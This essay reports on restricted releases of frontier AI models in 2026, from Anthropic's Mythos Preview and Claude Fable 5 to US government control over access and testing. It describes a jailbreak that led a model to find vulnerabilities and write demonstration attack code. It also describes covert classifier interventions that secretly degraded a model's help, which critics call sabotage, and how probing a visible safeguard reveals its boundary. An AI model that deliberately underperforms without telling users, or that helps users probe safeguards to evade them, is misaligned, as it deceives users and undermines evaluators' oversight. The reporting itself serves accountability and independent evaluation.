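Anthropic's main argument for withholding the model was that the maintainers of important software needed time to find and fix flaws before other developers reached similar capabilities, which it expected to happen soon. Carlini and colleagues compared the model to fuzzers, tools that feed a program random inputs until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security specialists had feared, but defenders now rely on them. Anthropic's researchers expect language models to favor defenders in the long run too, though attackers could gain the advantage first if developers release such models carelessly.

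In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were most concerned that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine them into a complete one. That ability was one of the primary reasons for the limited rollout, but most of the later criticism concerned the model's ability to find flaws.

Partners also received a model with fewer restrictions than a public version would have. Anthropic monitored them for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, since legitimate defenders sometimes need to build exploits. The looser restrictions made this version more dangerous if malicious users got access to it, and also made it the one an outside evaluator would most want to test.

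The case for restriction persuaded some people outside the company, including the software developer Simon Willison, who wrote *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). But Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for such risks, told the New York Times that "we truly do not have all the answers" about releasing a model this powerful.

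Anthropic did not give a commercial reason for restricting the model, and its announcement does not mention a shortage of computing capacity. But it did have a commercial interest in the program. Once their credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) for input and $125 for output. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) advertised the model on the day of the announcement as Anthropic's most advanced to date. None of this shows that Anthropic restricted the model to make money, and a public release might well have earned more.

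There were also reports of unauthorized access to the model. A breach would weaken the case for the restriction, which would then be keeping out critics who obeyed the rules but not intruders. It would also give more reason to worry about leaks, because each organization given access is another possible way in.

### Claims that outsiders could not check

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, complained that Anthropic had not published a false-positive rate (how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there) or compared the model with existing automated security tools. In remarks quoted in AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she said that withholding the model even from independent evaluators served the company's "safety first" image, because Anthropic could present the restriction as a public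 service. In her view, the restriction "simply obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims".

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and David Lie made a similar argument in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security ten days after the announcement. They thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, and saw its decision to hold the model back as evidence of this. But they called the published results a "highlight reel" and said nobody could tell from them how typical the successes were. Anthropic had reported that human specialists checked 198 of the model's vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Schneier and Lie pointed out that this left the rate of false alarms in the unfiltered output unknown.

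Even these critics overstated one of Anthropic's results. They wrote that Mythos had turned Firefox flaws it had found into 181 usable attacks, but Opus 4.6 had found the crashes Mythos started from, and the attacks worked only against part of the browser. Public summaries can easily omit such details, which supports the critics' request for more data.

Their second objection was that Glasswing excluded the specialists who defend more obscure software, such as the code that runs medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banks. The model probably performs best on widely used software, because it trained on so much of it, and Glasswing's members mostly maintain software of that kind. But an attacker who knew an obscure system well could supply the expertise the model lacks. Schneier and Lie wanted independent audits, mandatory disclosure of overall performance figures, and funded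 access for academic and civil-society researchers. They did not ask Anthropic to release the model widely.

Gary McGraw, a veteran security researcher, went further, saying "The technology is not too dangerous to release" in the New York Times report that appeared as The Star's *Is Anthropic’s new AI really that scary?* (2026). He argued that hoarding such a tool does not solve the real problem. In the same report, Pavel Gurvich, who runs the security company Tenzai, objected that Anthropic had made "very bold claims that we can't assess". McGraw's position holds only if defenders with wide access would fix flaws faster than attackers with the same access could use them. The early evidence on repairs was discouraging. A person familiar with the model said in The Star's *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) that it found more flaws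 than its predecessors with a less detailed prompt, but that organizations were not ready to process so many.

Another critic, Davi Ottenheimer, observed in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* that the system card's cybersecurity section gave neither a count of newly discovered flaws nor a false-positive rate. He was right about the system card, but Carlini and colleagues had given some relevant information elsewhere. They concentrated on memory errors, which a standard tool can check automatically, and with that tool they had not yet found a false positive in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. This answers Ottenheimer's complaint for memory errors, but not for the many kinds of flaw that no tool can confirm automatically.

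A fuller answer came in May. Anthropic reported that the model had by then listed 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms, with Anthropic handling a few cases itself, had assessed 1,752 of the serious ones:

| Result of the assessment | Number | Share of 1,752 |
|---|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 1,587 | 90.6% |
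| Real, and of high or critical severity | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Not a real vulnerability | 165 | 9.4% |

A false-alarm rate of about one in eleven is low enough for the model to be very useful. But the rate covers only reports that had passed an initial sorting, so it isn't the unfiltered rate that Schneier and Lie had asked for. The severity ratings were less accurate than the April figure suggested. About three in ten of the real flaws were less serious than the model had estimated. The two samples are not strictly comparable, but the larger one gave a less favorable result, which is a good reason not to settle such questions on a developer's first figures.

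Schneier remained dissatisfied in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He welcomed the discoveries but wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was still withholding details. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck calculated that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer. Anthropic attributed the delay to the need for human review. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the secrecy that protects unpatched software will also prevent outside checks for a long time.

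### What the tests with existing models refute

Stanislav Fort, a former Anthropic researcher, runs AISLE, a company that sells AI-assisted bug hunting and so competes with Project Glasswing. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he isolated the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models he tried recognized a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The smallest cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model reconstructed the whole chain of errors behind it, while another that had done well on FreeBSD said the code was safe.

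Fort was clear that he had not shown that these models could find and exploit the flaws unaided. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* makes the same point against people who cited his work as showing more than it did. It explains that the small models received detailed context, including which code to examine, whereas Mythos Preview had to search whole projects, which is much harder.

In a follow-up test prompted by a reader's question, Fort gave six models the FreeBSD code both before and after its repair, three times each. They found the flaw in the original every time, but they also reported a vulnerability in the repaired version in 12 of 18 runs. Only one model was right every time. If a model with that error rate scanned 1,000 pieces of code, one of them flawed, it would probably find the flaw but also raise about 666 false alarms. The false-alarm rate in practice would probably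 be lower, because repaired code looks much like flawed code and the prompt encouraged the models to find something. Fort concluded that the surrounding system of checks matters more than the model.

Fort's results refute the claim that only a restricted model can recognize flaws like these. They also weaken the case for secrecy about discovery, since an attacker who can narrow the search already has cheap tools. They do not refute Anthropic's claim about building exploits. The attack that Mythos Preview built on the FreeBSD flaw needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw allowed only about 304 at a time, so Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 requests. When Fort described the obstacle to the small models, none proposed this solution. Several proposed plausible alternatives, which he did not test.

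In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached a similarly divided conclusion. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them measuring exploit building, into a single index. The version of Mythos that Glasswing partners received scored about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. Epoch was much less sure that Mythos was ahead at finding flaws alone. Schneier had said in June that Mythos was no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The index contradicts him only if exploit building counts as part of the same skill.

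Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch noted that a better model or much more spending on the search could have caused the increase. An experiment that gave Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget and code could separate the two explanations, but an independent group would need access to Mythos Preview to run it. The closest natural test was on curl, a heavily audited software library whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

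### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The best outside check on the claim came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had built its own tests and used them on many other models, so it did not have to rely on Anthropic's examples. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of result.

The first came from capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges. No model had completed one at that level before April 2025.

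The second test, "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview could not complete another simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment.

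AISI's test networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. With only ten attempts, the three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

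AISI later tested a newer version of the model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos Preview each completed the first simulation in 3 of 10. Epoch believes that some of the public argument came from confusing the two versions, since people who thought Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5 were often looking at the earlier version's results.

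AISI's results support Anthropic's claim that the model was a real advance. They do not settle whether withholding it was right, and OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 makes that harder to judge. GPT-5.5 matched the early Mythos Preview on this test, and as Epoch notes, no cyber catastrophe followed its launch. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but little evidence about the stronger version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners had. AISI also did not measure false alarms in real software, the critics' main question.

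An independent group with access would still have needed money to repeat AISI's experiment. At Anthropic's list prices, ten attempts using the full 100 million tokens each would cost between $25,000 (all input) and $125,000 (all output). Few university groups could afford that without the funding that Schneier and Lie proposed.

### Similar restrictions at OpenAI and Google

Other developers soon adopted the same pattern. Schneier and Lie noted in April that OpenAI would not release GPT-5.4-Cyber to the general public because of its danger, and OpenAI has also restricted models for biology. On 30 September, Google announced that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being, as AFP reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026). Anthropic split Mythos Preview's successor into Claude Fable 5, a public version with more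 safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which it gave to a few trusted partners. On 6 October, it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals, including independent researchers, can apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

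## Claude Fable 5: limits on AI research that users could not see

On 9 June 2026, two months after it withheld Mythos Preview, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, but classifiers limit what the public can do with it. Anyone could now question the model, though answers on the most dangerous subjects might come from a weaker model.

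### How a restriction works request by request

Fable 5 answers normally unless the classifiers find a restricted subject in the request. If they do, the system can refuse, pass the request to a less capable model, or let Fable 5 answer with reduced abilities.

Anthropic used visible refusals and fallbacks for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers). Its apps sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Programmers who connected their own software to the model instead got a refusal with a reason, unless they had opted into automatic fallback.

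Most users rarely met these limits. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. But the restriction was close to total for someone testing a dangerous ability. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because those tasks fell back to Opus 4.8, so a security researcher could not use the public model to check Anthropic's claims about Mythos 5.

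Anthropic chose to weaken Claude Fable 5's help with AI development in ways users could not see. It has since replaced the original passage in the system card, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces it. The limits applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development" (work on the most advanced large language models). Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the systems that run the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of specialized chips. The system could rewrite the user's prompt, shift the model's internal activity with "steering vectors", or alter the model with a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

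Users would see no notice when it happened. Anthropic disclosed the practice in general terms on page 13 of a 319-page document.

Anthropic imposed these limits even though it found, in the same system card, that the model had not reached its threshold for automated AI research. It said it worried that Claude could speed up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without similar safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this danger was. It also noted that its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, and elsewhere in the card it called the limits "competitive use safeguards". The limits therefore had an openly commercial side as well as a safety rationale.

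Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), saw a tension between the finding and the limits, because both concern essentially the same ability. The two can be reconciled, since a model that made a rival's research 20% faster might be worth keeping from that rival and still fall far short of the doubled pace the threshold describes. But Anthropic had not published a criterion for this lower level of concern, so outsiders could not check whether the model met it.

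### Why hidden weakening spoils a test

Suppose a model can solve 80% of 100 programming tasks. A classifier flags 25 of the tasks, and a hidden intervention cuts the model's success rate on those to 40%. The model solves 10 of the 25 flagged tasks and 60 of the other 75, so the evaluator records a score of 70%.

If the system had openly refused the 25 tasks, the evaluator would have seen 60 successes in 75 answers and reported an 80% success rate, noting that a quarter of the test was blocked. That result would be true but incomplete, since the blocked tasks may be harder than the rest.

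In general, the measured score is

*m* = (1 − *f*)*p* + *fq*,

where *f* is the share of tasks flagged, *p* the model's normal success rate and *q* its weakened one. An evaluator who sees each refusal can count *f* and measure *p*. One who sees nothing has only *m*, and a score of 70% looks exactly like that of a weaker model that nobody has tampered with.

A bigger test makes this worse. With 400 tasks and a score of 70%, the usual 95% interval runs from about 65.5% to 74.5%, and the evaluator would be confident in a range that excludes the true figure.

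Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% of traffic was reassuring for the average customer but of little use to an evaluator, because *f* depends on what the user asks. Someone testing whether the model can build a training pipeline might have nearly every task flagged, and would then measure close to 40%.

The hidden limits made Fable 5 look less capable, so outsiders who used it to check Anthropic's finding on AI research would have been more likely to agree with the finding, whether or not it was right. METR did agree after its own tests, but nothing suggests that the hidden limits affected those tests. Anthropic gives the evaluators it engages different versions of its models, including helpful-only ones. Critics without an invitation were the most exposed to the error because they had to use the public product.

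The 70% figure correctly describes what the public gets, but it is the wrong number for a threshold finding. Such a finding concerns what the underlying model can do for Anthropic's staff, trusted partners or anyone who steals the weights.

An evaluator who suspected interference could look for it by disguising half the tasks as ordinary programming and comparing the scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between scores of 70% and 80%, the evaluator would need about 290 tasks of each kind. Even then, the scores might differ because the disguise changed how hard the tasks were.

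The system card contains an example of how much better open fallback is for measurement. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming work, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic disclosed that safeguards had interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials and that Opus 4.8 had finished them, so readers can at least estimate where Fable 5 lost points. If the uninterrupted trials succeeded at Mythos 5's rate, the interrupted ones succeeded only about 70% of the time, well below the 82.7% that Opus 4.8 scored on the whole test. The flagged tasks may have been harder, or changing models midway may have lowered the success rate.

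### The backlash and the reversal

AI researchers found the passage within hours of release. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote on Interconnects that a model that becomes less intelligent without his knowledge is "categorically misaligned". He said he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field, and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it had for biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported fears that the limits would stop academics from benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest.

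Other critics focused on power. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI. Howard objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, so the frontier would advance anyway and the imbalance of power would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety hype to justify monopolistic behavior. Ball, who often takes Anthropic's safety concerns seriously, was commenting on how the policy looked.

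Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the release. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. The company said an invisible safeguard can be narrower and causes few false alarms, which let it ship sooner. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

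The technical part of this argument is sound. Mowshowitz explains that when a downgrade is visible, someone trying to evade the classifier can reword a request until the notice stops appearing, and so learn where the boundary lies. To keep a safety margin, the developer then has to block many more harmless requests. But Mowshowitz thought hidden downgrades did more harm, because they made far more people suspicious than they affected. If a tenth of all organizations wonder whether an odd answer about machine learning is deliberate, that is worse than openly downgrading ten times as many requests.

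Flagged requests now either fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice or return a reason to the programmer. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June and recorded the change in its changelog, but dropped the 0.03% estimate. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false alarms.

The restriction stayed, and Anthropic still decides which requests count as frontier development. Willison wanted the company to drop the whole category. *Behold Mythos!* in effect called for the same thing, comparing the rule to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing applications. Making the restriction visible does not address that objection, which is about competition. It does largely address the objection about testing, because evaluators can now count the requests that Fable 5 did not handle. But they still don't have the model's answers to those requests, and they need Anthropic's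 permission to use a less restricted version if they want to measure how well the model does AI research.

### The biology filter and its exceptions

The biology limits were visible from the start, affected far more people than the limits on AI research, and were more closely tied to a threshold. Anthropic treated the model as past its lower biological threshold. It judged that the model had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons, but found this much less clear than for earlier models.

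The strongest evidence of danger came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defense against an engineered crop fungus. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which suggested that the model could make up for missing expertise. Because six teams is a very small sample, outside biologists would have good reason to repeat the exercise, but if they used Fable 5, they would have been testing Opus 4.8 instead.

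The filter also caught many prompts unrelated to weapons. The Understanding AI article reports that its author's question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade. Silicon Canals collected reports of downgrades after questions about mitochondria and mRNA vaccines, and a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling said that typing "Hello" in Anthropic's programming tool could trigger one.

Because the blocks were visible, outsiders could measure them. An unsigned test on the site seconds0 put 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered them all. The filter blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology but only 11 of 15 on virology, and none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. With only 15 questions per subject, the difference between high-school biology and virology could be chance. Anyone could repeat the test cheaply,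 but nobody could have tested the hidden limits this way.

Anthropic had expected these complaints. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published on 7 August 2026, explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because a more precise filter would have delayed it by weeks or months. The update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. But *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that when the company restored the model after a federal order had taken it offline, a new cyber classifier flagged harmless programming requests more often.

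Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional biologists still could not use Fable 5 for their research. Anthropic set up a trusted access program for them with the US government, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals a version with looser biology safeguards for research and development. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the program had enrolled its first participants by September, and Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US organizations. The program may well help drug researchers, but a critic who wants to test the danger finding must qualify as a life-science professional and pass Anthropic's vetting.

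The same announcement offers no comparable program for people who study AI development, the group that the June limits had affected.

### Were safety researchers a target?

The evidence suggests that the rule was broad enough to affect safety researchers, but there is no sign that Anthropic aimed it at them. It sorted requests by subject, without reference to who was asking or why. Its examples concern building large models, whereas most safety testing consists of questioning finished ones. Anthropic later said that its main concern was foreign adversaries. In a statement to The Register, reported by Silicon Canals, it described the rule's scope as frontier-scale data pipelines and low-level code for certain unusual chips.

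Anthropic said that competitors were a target. Safety researchers do some of the same work. Some train their own models, as Lambert does, and others test whether a model can carry out AI research by giving it the tasks that the classifier looked for. A rule that ignores purpose treats such a test the same as actual AI research.

No published account identifies a safety evaluation that the hidden limits distorted. The limits were in force for only a day or two, and Anthropic expected them to affect few organizations, so they may not have distorted any. But the absence of known cases is weak evidence of that, because an affected evaluator would have had no way to notice.

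Public pressure worked very quickly. It helped that Anthropic had disclosed the practice, that the people it offended were prominent customers with large audiences, and that a visible alternative already existed for biology and cybersecurity. Biologists complained just as early about the biology filter but waited two months for a substantial improvement, probably because that filter was much harder to fix and Anthropic thought the danger was greater.

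Users could protest against the hidden interventions only because the paragraph on page 13 disclosed them. Outsiders also have to trust that the interventions have stopped. Lambert welcomed the change but said it did not fully repair the broken trust, and Mowshowitz noted that some users doubted Anthropic had ended the practice. Customers cannot tell from a disappointing answer whether the interventions continue, but an auditor could check using the company's records of how it handled each request.

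## The United States: government takes over the decision

On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users. Later that month, federal officials had OpenAI restrict a new model to a small group of customers, and in September they asked both companies to keep new models from the UK's AI Security Institute. This was outside adjudication, since the government rather than the developer decided who could use a model. But the government had its own interests. It was a customer of the AI companies and Anthropic's opponent in court, and it wanted American AI to stay ahead of China's.

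### The executive order of 2 June

The Commerce Department already had a small testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that officials wanted to understand the security implications of powerful models before they reached the market. This was a sharp change for an administration that had favored rapid innovation without guardrails.

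On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The only danger it addresses is hacking. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, decides whether a model has reached that threshold. The director must first consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House.

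Developers take part voluntarily. A company can ask whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under the text, the government gets access before the trusted partners as well as the public, though some news reports described this as a review before public release. An evaluator who received early access as a trusted partner would have to wait. The order rules out using this process as a mandatory license and creates no rights enforceable in court.

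The order set the cyber threshold that Anthropic's framework lacked, but outsiders cannot read it. Critics can at least argue about the meaning of a vague phrase such as "significantly help" when they can read it. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the agencies decide what is appropriate. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, and that no outside expert can catch mistakes.

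Officials met technology leaders on 4 August, three days after the 60-day deadline, to finalize the review process. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), the process would apply only to closed models, and it was unclear whether the White House would ever publish the details. Outsiders can test models with downloadable weights without asking permission, but these models would be exempt from review even though developers cannot recall them after release.

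### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June directive was separate from this voluntary process. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense and security think tank RUSI, quotes his letter as suspending access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". That included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

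In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards, but it had received only verbal evidence of one. Anthropic later reported that researchers at Amazon, one of its main backers, had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code demonstrating an attack.

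Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tried could produce the demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford who also works for an AI security company, reached a similar conclusion. He reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes him as saying that almost nobody in his industry saw "any factual basis for this action".

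The government had cause for concern beyond the Amazon report. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5, the same model without Fable's safeguards, was too dangerous to release. An easy way around those safeguards could have given the public the dangerous version. The published evidence does not suggest that Amazon's technique did this, but on 12 June officials had reason to wonder what a similar technique might unlock.

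David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for the alarm in Washington. He said Dario Amodei had come to the capital in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", though Sacks conceded that there was some truth in the warning. A developer that declares its model dangerous may therefore lose control over access instead of gaining it. This risk discourages developers from overstating a model's danger, but it also discourages honest warnings.

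Lutnick wrote on 26 June that Anthropic's work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". He allowed Mythos 5 to return to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. The controls on Fable 5 ended on 30 June, 18 days after the order, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers got the model back the next day.

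By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The company reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's summary is the only public account of the testers' opinion. If it is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order.

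The suspension also shut out the people best placed to check the government's claim. The UK institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the ban on foreign nationals barred its British staff from using the model. American academics lost access too, because Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. A researcher who doubted that the bypass was serious could test other models, as Anthropic did, but could not repeat Amazon's experiment on Fable 5.

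### OpenAI's approved customers

Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the administration asked, rather than ordered, OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners because of its advanced capabilities. According to Gold's source, OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos.

OpenAI agreed, and announced the limited release on 26 June in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the series, did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI said it was releasing the model in phases partly because it was uncertain how people might use it, but attributed the small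 first group to the government's request.

O'Brien reported that there were roughly 20 customers and that the administration had approved them. OpenAI had not named any of them and wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. The first description implies more government control than the second. A published rule for choosing the customers might have shown which was right, but there was none.

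Sam Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI publicly complained that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that appointees were deciding, company by company, who got the model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." She and the Republican Jay Obernolte had drafted a bill to require independent audits of frontier developers.

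The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday* that the Commerce Department had approved a general release after CAISI ran more tests. OpenAI began the rollout on 9 July, 13 days after the preview started. There were still no binding standards for releasing such models, so outsiders could not tell which result had satisfied the department.

The dispute then moved to the companies' trusted access programs. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described a CNBC report that the government now had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak. A White House official replied that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had good reason to comply, because it had received its request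 less than two weeks after the government forced a competitor's best models offline.

### Keeping new models from British testers

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) adds in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it the next day.

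A senior US official gave Politico two reasons. One was that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This is a serious argument, and it resembles Anthropic's own case for withholding Mythos Preview, which was that defenders need time to fix flaws in their software before a model that can find them spreads further. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) noted that officials were weighing the cyber risks of increasingly capable models after a series of incidents.

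The other reason was "Because they're American companies", and the official described the practice as policy for every new frontier model. Unlike the argument about unrepaired software, this reason would apply whether or not a model was found to cross a danger threshold, so proof that a particular model was safe would not have helped the British testers.

Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request covered these models and that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. The first was Mythos 5.1, which a group of American organizations had but an allied government's specialist testers did not. Anthropic said it was working with the government to include international partners.

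The institute relies on voluntary access, so it could not demand the models. Its loss of access mattered outside Britain because its tests had provided the best independent evidence about Mythos Preview. An American review could have replaced some of that work, but only if the US government had published the results.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cited a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision and that companies could again give the institute early access. Trump's representatives did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters. The public learned of both the request and its withdrawal from newspapers, about two and a half weeks apart, and had no published decision to examine. Britain could at least raise the matter with Washington directly, which a university laboratory in the same position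 could not have done.

### The US testing center moves closer to the White House

During these months, the government's own testing center was becoming less independent and less open. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News, found that the White House's influence over the center had grown. The administration had by then renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

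A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a similar account from The Information. Three senior officials at the center were to report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross's office had reportedly asked the companies to withhold models from Britain. Under this arrangement, he would have had influence over both the American tests and whether a foreign institute could run its own.

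The center was poorly placed to resist pressure. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute was filling in as director. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart spends. It had also stopped publishing its evaluations. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter mentioned reports that officials had told the center to stop days after the June executive order, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

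Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, which it badly needs. The AP report does not identify any finding that officials changed, but outsiders are unlikely to notice such a change when a tester does not publish its results. An independent check is needed all the more because the safety pact Trump reached with leading companies in September relies on the companies to police themselves.

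### How far the security reasons go

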